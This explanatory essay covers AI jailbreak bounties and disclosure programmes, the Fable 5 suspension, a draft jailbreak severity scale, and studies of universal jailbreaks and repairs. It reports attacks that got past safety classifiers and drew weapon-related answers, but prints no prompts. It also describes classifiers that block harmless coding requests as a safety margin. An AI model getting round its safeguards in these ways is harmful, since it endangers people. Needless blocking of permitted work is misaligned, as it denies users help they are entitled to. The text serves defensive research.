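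Other large developers do less. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, exclude jailbreaks from whatever bounty or disclosure programmes they have. Google does accept three of the four categories of prompt attack it recognises, but it sends violations of its content rules to other channels, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). One reason Google gives for rejecting jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. That makes sense for an account-security team, which protects users from one another, but it doesn't address a user who wants to build a weapon to harm people elsewhere.

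### What smaller companies accept

Most companies that sell AI products are much smaller than these, and many have no bounty. Piao and colleagues collected the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, including makers of models, apps and tools for building them. About 40% offered rewards. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%), not even a security email address.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Vendors that don't mention them may still fix them. The programming tool Cursor, for example, had no rule about AI flaws, but it fixed one that let an attacker run code through its agent. But a researcher deciding whether to spend a week on a report can't know in advance whether such a vendor will act on it.

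Companies that did mention AI flaws were most willing to accept reports of the ones that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, as did ten of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Only three of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them, and one of the seven that mentioned hallucinations did. The numbers are small, so a few companies changing their rules would alter these proportions a great deal.

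Eight vendors said they excluded a flaw because it had too little demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because such flaws could not be reproduced reliably. Of 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same rewards as for other flaws, nine offered more than for most comparable flaws, and four offered less.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these vendors in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of incidents by one count, and toxic or false content made up 47% by another, so their conclusion that most incidents concern harmful or false content is slightly overstated. Such content was still a very common problem, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about it.

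Paying for more jailbreaks would not necessarily fix this mismatch, because many content failures happen when someone uses a chatbot normally. Nobody had to jailbreak Gemini to get pictures of black Founding Fathers, or GPT-4o to get praise for stopping medication. The database probably overstates the share of content problems, since newspapers are more likely to cover an offensive answer than a data leak that a company has quietly repaired.

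A few organisations have offered bias bounties for this kind of failure, rewarding people who show that a system treats groups unfairly. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025), Kucenko, Dennler and He searched for such programmes in November 2024 and found only five, all temporary contests. Twitter ran the earliest in 2021, after users complained of racial bias in a tool that cropped pictures. It gave participants a week to examine the tool, shared the code, paid five winners a total of $7,000 and let participants publish their findings.

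Even this fairly open contest involved awkward choices about grading. Twitter gave more points to harms that affected more people, which critics said would discourage anyone from looking for harm to small groups. The contest, the only public one Twitter ever ran, was also low-risk for the company because it had already published its own analysis and partly withdrawn the tool.

### What does the money buy?

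A developer may offer a bounty for jailbreaks to find and block specific weaknesses, or to get evidence that its safeguards are hard to break. The best-known results come from two challenges that Anthropic ran to test its Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers it uses against requests about weapons.

In the first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, which made it easier to defend.

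Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels of questions on chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners a total of $55,000, which is about $15 for each hour participants spent, although almost all of them got nothing.

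These results suggest that the classifiers made jailbreaking a lot of work, though how much is harder to say. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a steady rate, finding none in 3,000 hours would imply, with 95% confidence, a rate below about one per 1,000 hours. One attacker would need half a year of full-time work to put in 1,000 hours, but a large online community could do it in an evening or two. The public challenge reached 3,700 hours within days, and once one person has a working method, others can copy it.

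The rate also depends on who is trying and what they are trying to do. Amazon's researchers quickly found a narrower jailbreak for Fable 5 after Anthropic's bounty had produced no universal one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. An unclaimed reward is therefore decent evidence that a safeguard resisted the people who accepted the terms, on the questions the company had chosen, but weaker evidence that it would resist people who never applied.

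Companies have published less about the later programmes. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced Anthropic's May 2025 test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic updated the post when the test ended, but didn't include the number of participants, the hours they spent or the amount they won. OpenAI announced its $50,000 reward without saying whether anyone had won the earlier $25,000 one.

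#### Google's experiment with higher rewards

Nobody seems to have published a study of how higher rewards affect jailbreak reports. The closest evidence concerns ordinary security flaws. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bounty, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for the least sensitive systems stayed the same.

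*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), by Wang, Banchio and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The researchers counted 957 distinct flaws from 487 people. After the increase, Google received about 13 more a month, a rise of roughly 37%.

That comparison doesn't prove that the money was responsible, because the number might have been changing anyway. The researchers therefore fitted a trend to the months on either side of July 2024 and estimated how far the number jumped at that point. They estimated a rise of 10 flaws a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28, so the data are compatible with either a large effect on the total or none.

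The evidence is better for the most valuable flaws. Google received three more Tier 0 flaws a month, and the estimated jump in July 2024 was a statistically significant 2.3. Two other Google bounties that kept their old rewards showed no significant change over the same period. Higher pay seems the most likely explanation, though something else that affected only the main bounty could have happened that July.

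Wang and colleagues also calculated elasticities, which compare the percentage change in the number of flaws with the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means the two rose by the same percentage.

- **High-severity flaws:** 0.24. The average reward rose by 230%, from about $2,300 to $7,600, but the number of flaws rose by only 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month.
- **High-merit reports:** 1.34. Reviewers use this label for reports of exceptional quality. The average reward rose by 157% and the number of reports by 211%, from 1.5 to 4.7 a month.
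- **Tier 0 flaws:** 7.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4.

The Tier 0 figure is so uncertain because there were few such flaws. People probably responded strongly, but a company would be unwise to budget as if each 1% rise in pay would bring 7% more reports of its most important flaws. The interval for high-merit reports runs from 0.36 to 5.39, so their number could have risen faster or more slowly than the rewards.

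Extra flaws can be expensive when the number of reports responds weakly to higher rewards. Google's monthly spending on high-severity flaws rose from roughly $23,000 to $116,000, judging by the average rewards and numbers of reports. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in reports, Google paid about $17,000 for each additional flaw, because it also paid more for the flaws it would have received anyway. That may still be cheap compared with the damage a serious flaw could do.

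The number of newcomers each month didn't rise noticeably, but a small group of them were very productive. People who had taken part before also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues suggest that some participants are professionals who go where the pay is good, while others report flaws they happen to notice and care less about the amount. If some of the productive newcomers came from other companies' bounty programs, those companies lost part of what Google gained.

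Even within ordinary software, Google's experience may not be typical. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes, in which the number of reports typically changed little with the size of the reward.

#### Why jailbreaks may be different

Google can usually fix a security flaw and stop paying for reports of it. A developer that blocks one jailbreak method may then have to pay for a similar one. A higher reward might bring in many reports without making the model much safer, unless each report helps the developer block a whole group of methods.

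Google's main bounty was open to the public, so new people could respond as soon as the rewards rose. In a jailbreak bounty, the developer chooses a limited number of participants. Doubling the reward may persuade them to work harder, but it can bring in new people only if the developer admits them.

People who find security flaws can often publish them once they are fixed, which helps them build a reputation and get work. Participants in the jailbreak bounties give that up, so part of the reward compensates them for staying silent. Many jailbreakers publish on X instead, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. To attract them, a bounty would have to offer money they value more than the audience.

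For these reasons, it is unclear whether OpenAI's doubled reward will also double the number of people who take part, the time they spend or the number who succeed. OpenAI could clear this up fairly easily by publishing these figures from before and after the increase.

### The dispute over secrecy

Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They have a professional interest in better terms for testers, but their criticism also draws on experience of how these programmes treat people.

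Their main complaint is about NDAs with no end date. OpenAI's covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Anthropic's covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Participants who find that a method also works on a competitor's model don't clearly have the right to tell that competitor or a government, so they have to choose between the bounty and the freedom to warn anyone else.

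Traditional software security long ago settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the company and keeps quiet for a limited period, often a few months, while the company prepares a fix. After that, the person may publish, so the company can't hide the flaw indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that NDAs have been spreading in ordinary bug bounties too, so AI companies didn't invent the practice.

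The companies have a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works, especially since a biological weapon would do far more harm than a stolen password. It also makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because they may reveal what the developer's experts consider most dangerous, and a model trained on leaked questions could pass the test without being safer in general.

The case for keeping a jailbreak secret is weaker once the developer has blocked it. The method might still work on another company's model, or in a slightly altered form, which is a reason not to publish the exact prompt. But if other models are vulnerable, their developers need to know. As with red-team reports, companies could also safely publish summary figures, such as how many universal jailbreaks a bounty found and how long they took to fix.

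Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms along these lines. An NDA would continue to cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but participants could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They could also inform governments and other affected developers immediately. These terms would remove most of the danger in publication, though someone would have to decide how general a description has to be.

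Anthropic already accepts something similar for security flaws. The rules of its security bounty support researchers' right to publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and let them report similar flaws to other organisations. It has also opened an unpaid channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks that requires no NDA. Biological risks may justify stricter terms, but probably not permanent silence about everything.

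#### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The developer that pays the reward also decides whether a jailbreak qualifies for it, usually with a rubric that participants can't see. A universal jailbreak embarrasses a company that has advertised its safeguards, so the company has a reason to give the report a lower rating. Gleave says that developers dispute severity and set the timetable for repairs on their own, even when dealing with an established organisation like FAR.AI.

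A developer could reply that it also has a strong interest in finding real weaknesses, and that a bounty known for unfair grading would soon lose its good participants. It could add that a public rubric would show attackers which details of a weapon matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply, so this objection is partly valid in biology. The appeal they suggest to an independent expert avoids the problem, because the expert could see the rubric in confidence. They also want companies to publish how often their managers overruled the expert.

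#### Reports that nobody answers

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI through the company's email address for safety problems. The report contained screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats reports in general, and the company may have acted on this one without saying so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer a less charitable explanation, which is that a written record of a known danger could help someone sue. Whatever the reason, a person who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait, try again or warn someone else.

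Google thinks a bounty is the wrong tool for these problems. It says that repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and asks people to report them inside the product. This approach has some merit because anyone can press a button below a bad answer without an application or an NDA. For someone who has just received dangerous medical advice, that button is more useful than a $50,000 reward. Google presumably also receives many reports of ordinary failures that bounty hunters wouldn't bother with.

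Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting options and found them unsuitable for a serious jailbreak. They could mark an answer as unsafe but could not explain the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement and could not follow what happened to their report. Google warned on its form for legal complaints that it might take no action.

They also dispute that repairs have to take so long, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. If that is right, Google loses useful information by not asking for the method. It could keep the button for ordinary complaints and add a separate channel for people who have found a jailbreak that works repeatedly across dangerous subjects.

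Developers take some risk when they make honest reporting unattractive. Anthropic has argued that without a legitimate, well-paid channel, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others may publish out of frustration. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who made six Microsoft flaws public as an example of what can happen when companies threaten researchers or break promises. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, many comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, criticised its terms. One person in the field wrote that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

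### Safe harbour

A researcher testing a safeguard has to request things the developer forbids. The developer could close the researcher's account or, in principle, sue. A safe harbour is a promise not to do either to someone who tests a system in good faith.

Among the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, 67% of those that mentioned AI had a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest. That is encouraging, but a clause usually protects only testing that follows the policy, so a company can offer safe harbour and exclude jailbreaks from it in the same document.

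In its security rules, Anthropic says it won't take legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow them, but it reserves the right to decide who has done so. It excludes jailbreaks from the bounty under these rules and asks people to email them to another address. It is therefore arguably unclear whether the promise covers the testing needed to find a jailbreak. The promise also doesn't mention account bans, which are a more likely penalty than legal action.

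People accepted into a jailbreak bounty are in a safer position than other researchers, because the developer has invited them to attack the model and, at Anthropic, given them separate access for it. In practice, researchers who want the clearest permission have to accept the strictest confidentiality. A promise that covered jailbreak research outside bounties as well would give researchers clear permission without those confidentiality terms. Some criminals would claim to be researchers, so the promise would need limits. Developers could, for example, require prompt reporting and forbid sharing dangerous answers.

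### One report for several companies

A universal jailbreak may affect models from several developers, and many apps run on a model that another company made, so the person who finds a flaw may not know which company is responsible. Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers often didn't know about existing reporting channels, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some had asked Longpre's team where to report a flaw that affected several companies, and were usually told to fill in several different forms.

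Researchers compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems let people report anonymously, nine allowed some form of public disclosure, and eight shared reports or coordinated with other organisations. Developers told the researchers they needed to know which version of a model someone had used and how the person had accessed it, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

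Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, and refined it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The user first answers a few questions that classify the problem, and those answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a report in a standard machine-readable format, which the user can download or send through the tool to several developers, security organisations and incident databases at once.

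In many places, possessing sexual images of children is a crime whatever the reason, so someone who saves an AI-generated one as evidence may break the law. FLARE-AI also gives guidance on this, which only one of the 12 existing systems did.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, as a step towards the independent clearing house they want. It would resemble the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to the affected companies since 1988 and publishes advisories after repairs. FLARE-AI can already send reports into CERT's process. An AI clearing house would also grade jailbreaks by a common standard, notify every affected developer, pay rewards from a shared fund and publish how long repairs took.

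FLARE-AI can't make a developer read a report, pay for it or fix anything. It could also spread a dangerous method if one of the recipients had poor security. For now, it mainly lets a researcher write one good report and later show that several companies received it.

### Reports written by AI

Companies that make reporting easier will also receive more useless reports. Language models can produce a convincing description of a security flaw in seconds, whether or not the flaw exists, and an engineer may need hours to establish that it doesn't. The number of reports in the queue at Bugcrowd, one of the main bounty platforms, rose by 334% in three weeks, according to Oyama and colleagues.

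The curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer program, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. In May, GitHub, the code-hosting company, began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw. By July it had split its bounty into a public and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Other programmes ask for a deposit or limit how many reports a newcomer may send, and Node.js blocks people with no track record. Anthropic closes AI-written reports that turn out to be false or purely theoretical.

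Rules like these also discourage some good researchers. Oyama and colleagues write that the security company GitGuardian got no reward for reporting leaked private keys, because reviewers wanted proof that would have required an actual attack. Before curl ended its bounty, its maintainer acknowledged that even a lower reward would put off some highly skilled people.

Oyama and colleagues used a mathematical model to study when stricter rules are worth it. In the model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Stricter rules make reporting more trouble, so some researchers leave, but attackers are unaffected because they don't send reports. The company spends less time reading reports but suffers more successful attacks.

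In the model's main example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports cost nothing, the rules would raise the company's total costs by 9%. This increase shrinks as reading becomes more expensive, until the rules begin to save money. Companies that would lose more from an attack reach that point later, so they have more reason to tolerate bad reports. The numbers are illustrative, and the result assumes that the company leaves its rewards unchanged. Still, a company struggling to keep up with reports could easily overlook the cost of losing expert researchers.

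Jailbreak bounties are partly protected from the flood of false reports. The developer admits participants one by one and can test a claimed jailbreak on the secret questions, where a made-up method will fail. But a biologist may need some time to grade the answers from a real jailbreak, and language models easily produce convincing but wrong answers about pathogens.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public, year-round channels for reporting jailbreaks, but these would lose the protection that comes from screening applicants. A developer could keep most of that protection by automatically testing every submission on harmless questions that the safeguards also block, and sending specialists only the submissions that succeed. Anyone could then report a jailbreak without applying, and staff would not have to read large numbers of fabricated reports.

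## Does fixing one jailbreak fix others like it?

Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the US government's order, with a new classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the jailbreak Amazon had reported. But an attacker who can't use one technique will look for a similar one, so the value of the fix depends largely on how many similar techniques it also blocks.

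### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the government heard of it almost by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

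On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw its models. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. At 5.21 pm it received an order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and by about 10 pm both were offline.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the demonstration it had seen involved a few simple, previously known vulnerabilities. It added that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. Anthropic later gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

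The order gave no details of the danger, so most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from anonymous sources. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

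Officials were worried about more than this jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, at a time when Anthropic's choice of foreign partners for Mythos had damaged trust. They also quote Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, who thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

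The two sides were partly arguing about different things. If Anthropic's tests are right, this jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. But the company had justified the public release by citing the strength of its safeguards, and outsiders got past one of them within three days. Someone who expects minor jailbreaks to lead to serious ones could reasonably worry about that, even if this one was harmless.

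Outsiders could verify very little. Amazon did not confirm that it had run the tests, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The only outside expert known to have read the report was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. Anthropic chose her and sent her the report, but she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

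Moussouris concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had got Fable 5 to do ordinary defensive work on code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who signed had not read the report, so their letter is good evidence that defenders valued the model but weaker evidence about the flaw.

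### The repair and its safety margin

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on the new classifier. A small share of cases still get through, but the company expects the answers in those cases to lack the detail an attacker would need.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's summary of the government's view. The 99% figure is also Anthropic's own measurement, of one technique. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company also promised to let officials test future models before release.

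Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, so she seems to have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed. But she seems to have been right that the model would get worse for defenders, because the fix caused more false positives in routine coding. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

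The extra false positives come from what Anthropic calls the safety margin. The company sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are normal work for security professionals but dangerous when attackers do them. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging.

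Anthropic wants its classifiers to block every prohibited or high-risk request. To be surer of catching them, it also blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin.

A classifier is harder to jailbreak if it also blocks requests that score well below the danger level. Suppose it scores requests from 0 to 100, and those above 70 are dangerous. A jailbreak makes any request look 10 points safer than it is. If the classifier blocks scores above 70, the jailbreak lets through dangerous requests between 70 and 80. If it blocks scores above 40, the same jailbreak lets through only requests between 40 and 50, which are harmless. To get anything dangerous through, an attacker would need a jailbreak that lowers the score by more than 30 points.

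The margin therefore protects against weak jailbreaks that nobody has discovered yet, which a repair aimed at one technique may not do. But the margin also blocks every harmless request between 40 and 70.

Anthropic places Amazon's jailbreak inside this margin. On that view the safeguards worked, because the model did something they should have blocked but nothing dangerous. The company still had to fix the jailbreak, and the fix blocked more harmless requests. If every minor jailbreak is fixed this way, the model will gradually become less useful.

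### How serious is a jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the flaw was. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four axes.

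| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

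A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can't lower this level but may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer can't fix the jailbreak quickly.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding the flaw that month, the jailbreak would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. If someone jailbreaks a model into doing the same thing today, the attacker gains no capability, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

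Amazon's jailbreak would presumably be rated CJS-0 if eight other models could produce the same exploit. That is convenient for the company that drafted the scale, but it is also a sensible way to measure the harm a jailbreak adds. Oddly, it makes the score depend on other companies. If a competitor released an equally capable model without safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less serious, even though Fable 5 hadn't changed.

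The scale also gives little indication of how many similar techniques will still work after one is fixed, because breadth measures only how many tasks a single technique works on. The government could have accepted that Amazon's jailbreak was trivial and still have wanted to know how many similar ones would remain after a fix.

Researchers can report suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks through an unpaid programme on HackerOne. In June, Anthropic said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it had confirmed the severity. But the company still scores the reports itself, which was one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints about jailbreak bounties. A common standard may help if other companies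 adopt it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system in November, modelled on the one for ordinary software flaws.

### Few flaws or endless ones?

People in software security have long argued about whether repairing individual flaws makes a program safer. In a 2014 talk, the security expert Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces the number left for attackers if flaws are sparse, but makes almost no difference if they are dense. Bruce Schneier raised the same question that year while discussing whether intelligence agencies should disclose the flaws they find or keep them for their own use.

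Eric Rescorla had looked for evidence that repairs use up the supply of flaws a decade earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* If so, people should have found fewer flaws as a program got older. His data showed no clear decline, and he could not rule out that people kept finding flaws at a constant rate for years.

In a hypothetical system with 20 flaws, fixing 10 would remove half of them. If the system had 100 million, fixing 1,000 would remove only 0.001%, and an attacker wouldn't notice the difference.

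Fixing one jailbreak may or may not fix others like it, because jailbreaks come in families. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 are core strategies that can work on their own, and the rest modify them. They can be combined into more than 100 million valid variants.

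Suppose, again for illustration, that each core strategy defines a family of variants and that all the families are the same size. Each family then contains more than 4 million variants, so a repair that blocks a whole family removes millions more than one that blocks a single exact prompt. Blocking ten families would remove about 43% of all variants.

Even so, removing 43% of the variants might not slow an attacker much. If an attacker tries the 23 families in random order, and every family works until the developer repairs it, the first attempt succeeds when there are no repairs. The average number of attempts needed rises to 1.7 after 10 repairs, six after 20 and 12 after 22. Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs, so a developer that stops halfway gains little.

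### What FAR.AI found in leading models

Timm and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2026. They drew 1,000 jailbreak variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled 500 more. They tested the variants on models from four developers, using 360 harmful requests across five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). They screened the variants on small samples of the requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

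| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random variants. The success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain with Grok or Gemini. The expert did better by concentrating on a few effective building blocks, some of which worked in several domains and on both models.

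This is encouraging for anyone who has to repair a model, because it suggests that the huge number of variants relies on far fewer weaknesses, and that fixing those would block many variants at once. Timm and colleagues point out that flaws that are easy to find automatically should also be easy to fix, because a developer can run the same search and train on the results.

#### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

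SpaceXAI's Grok allows a rare before-and-after comparison, because Timm and colleagues tested two versions about two weeks apart. Ten of their expert's variants were universal jailbreaks for biological threats in Grok 4.3, and none were in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. The random search also found more in total in Grok 4.5.

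The improvement therefore seems to have covered many techniques within biology but not the same techniques in other domains. This may be because SpaceXAI added a safeguard that recognises dangerous biology however someone asks for it. Such a safeguard can block many jailbreaks, including new ones, but only for the subject it covers. If the company had made the model better at resisting the techniques themselves, the other domains should have improved too.

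A few of these jailbreaks may still work on Grok 4.5, despite the count of zero. A check by hand found that the automated graders missed 33% of successful biological jailbreak attempts. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would appear to work on only 67% of them, below the 75% threshold. The same graders found 10 jailbreaks that met the threshold in Grok 4.3, so the improvement is probably real.

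By contrast, blocking an exact prompt hardly protects against others like it. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have blocked the widely shared wording of public jailbreaks, so they rewrote the ones they had collected. The underlying methods still worked on Grok and Gemini. Some developers don't even block the wording. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

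#### How secure are Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol?

If a test of 1,000 random variants finds no universal jailbreaks, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of variants work. That is a good result, but if there are 100 million variants, as many as 300,000 could still work.

Other testers did find weaknesses in these models. Amazon's narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 would not have counted in FAR.AI's test, which looked only for universal ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused just 59% of OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreaks when tested without its classifiers, whereas FAR.AI tested each model as customers get it. The two tests also used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable. But they fit the idea that much of Sol's resistance comes from the safeguards around the model.

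Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which require more resources but can work better against strong safeguards. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that one such attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers on earlier Claude models. They also report that the most capable models lost little of their ability when jailbroken.

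More recent models still fail sometimes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 1.4% chance that a single attempt will get help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon. A developer may notice and ban someone who makes 50 attempts, so the difference between the two models could matter more than it seems.

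### Learning a family from one example

A developer can try to make a fix work against similar jailbreaks by training on more than the one reported. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues argued that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and react quickly to each, instead of relying on perfect safeguards at launch. They proposed having a language model write many variations on an observed jailbreak, which the developer then uses to improve the defence.

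The best defence tested was a classifier trained on the variations. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks that used the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of jailbreaks that used altered strategies it had not trained on by a factor of more than 15. For example, a strategy that originally worked 48% of the time would then work less than 0.2% of the time, or less than 3.2% in an altered form.

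That is good evidence that one report can lead to a fix for a whole family of jailbreaks. But the protection was much weaker against the altered strategies. Those strategies also came from a fixed set, whereas real attackers can keep changing their approach until something works.

#### Are newer models harder to jailbreak?

If repairs generalise and last, known jailbreaks should work less often on newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*JailMeter*, 2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models, four from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same series.

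They put most of their work into deciding what counts as a success, because earlier studies had disagreed. They collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that did not contain a typical refusal phrase. By their labels, only 73 of these, or 22%, fully answered the harmful question. The rest included answers that strayed off the subject or addressed a milder question.

Eight earlier ways of grading did badly on these answers, with accuracies from 29% to 81%. One counted almost every answer as a successful jailbreak, and two identified none of the real successes. JailMeter, which extracts the parts of an answer that bear on the original question and grades only those, was right 97% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used a smaller version of it to grade the 11 jailbreak methods again, some did substantially worse than their inventors had reported.

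A developer that relies on a poor grader could easily misjudge a repair. If the grader counts any willing answer as a successful jailbreak, a repair that makes the answers useless will appear to have failed. If it checks only for refusals, the developer may conclude that a polite but dangerous answer is safe.

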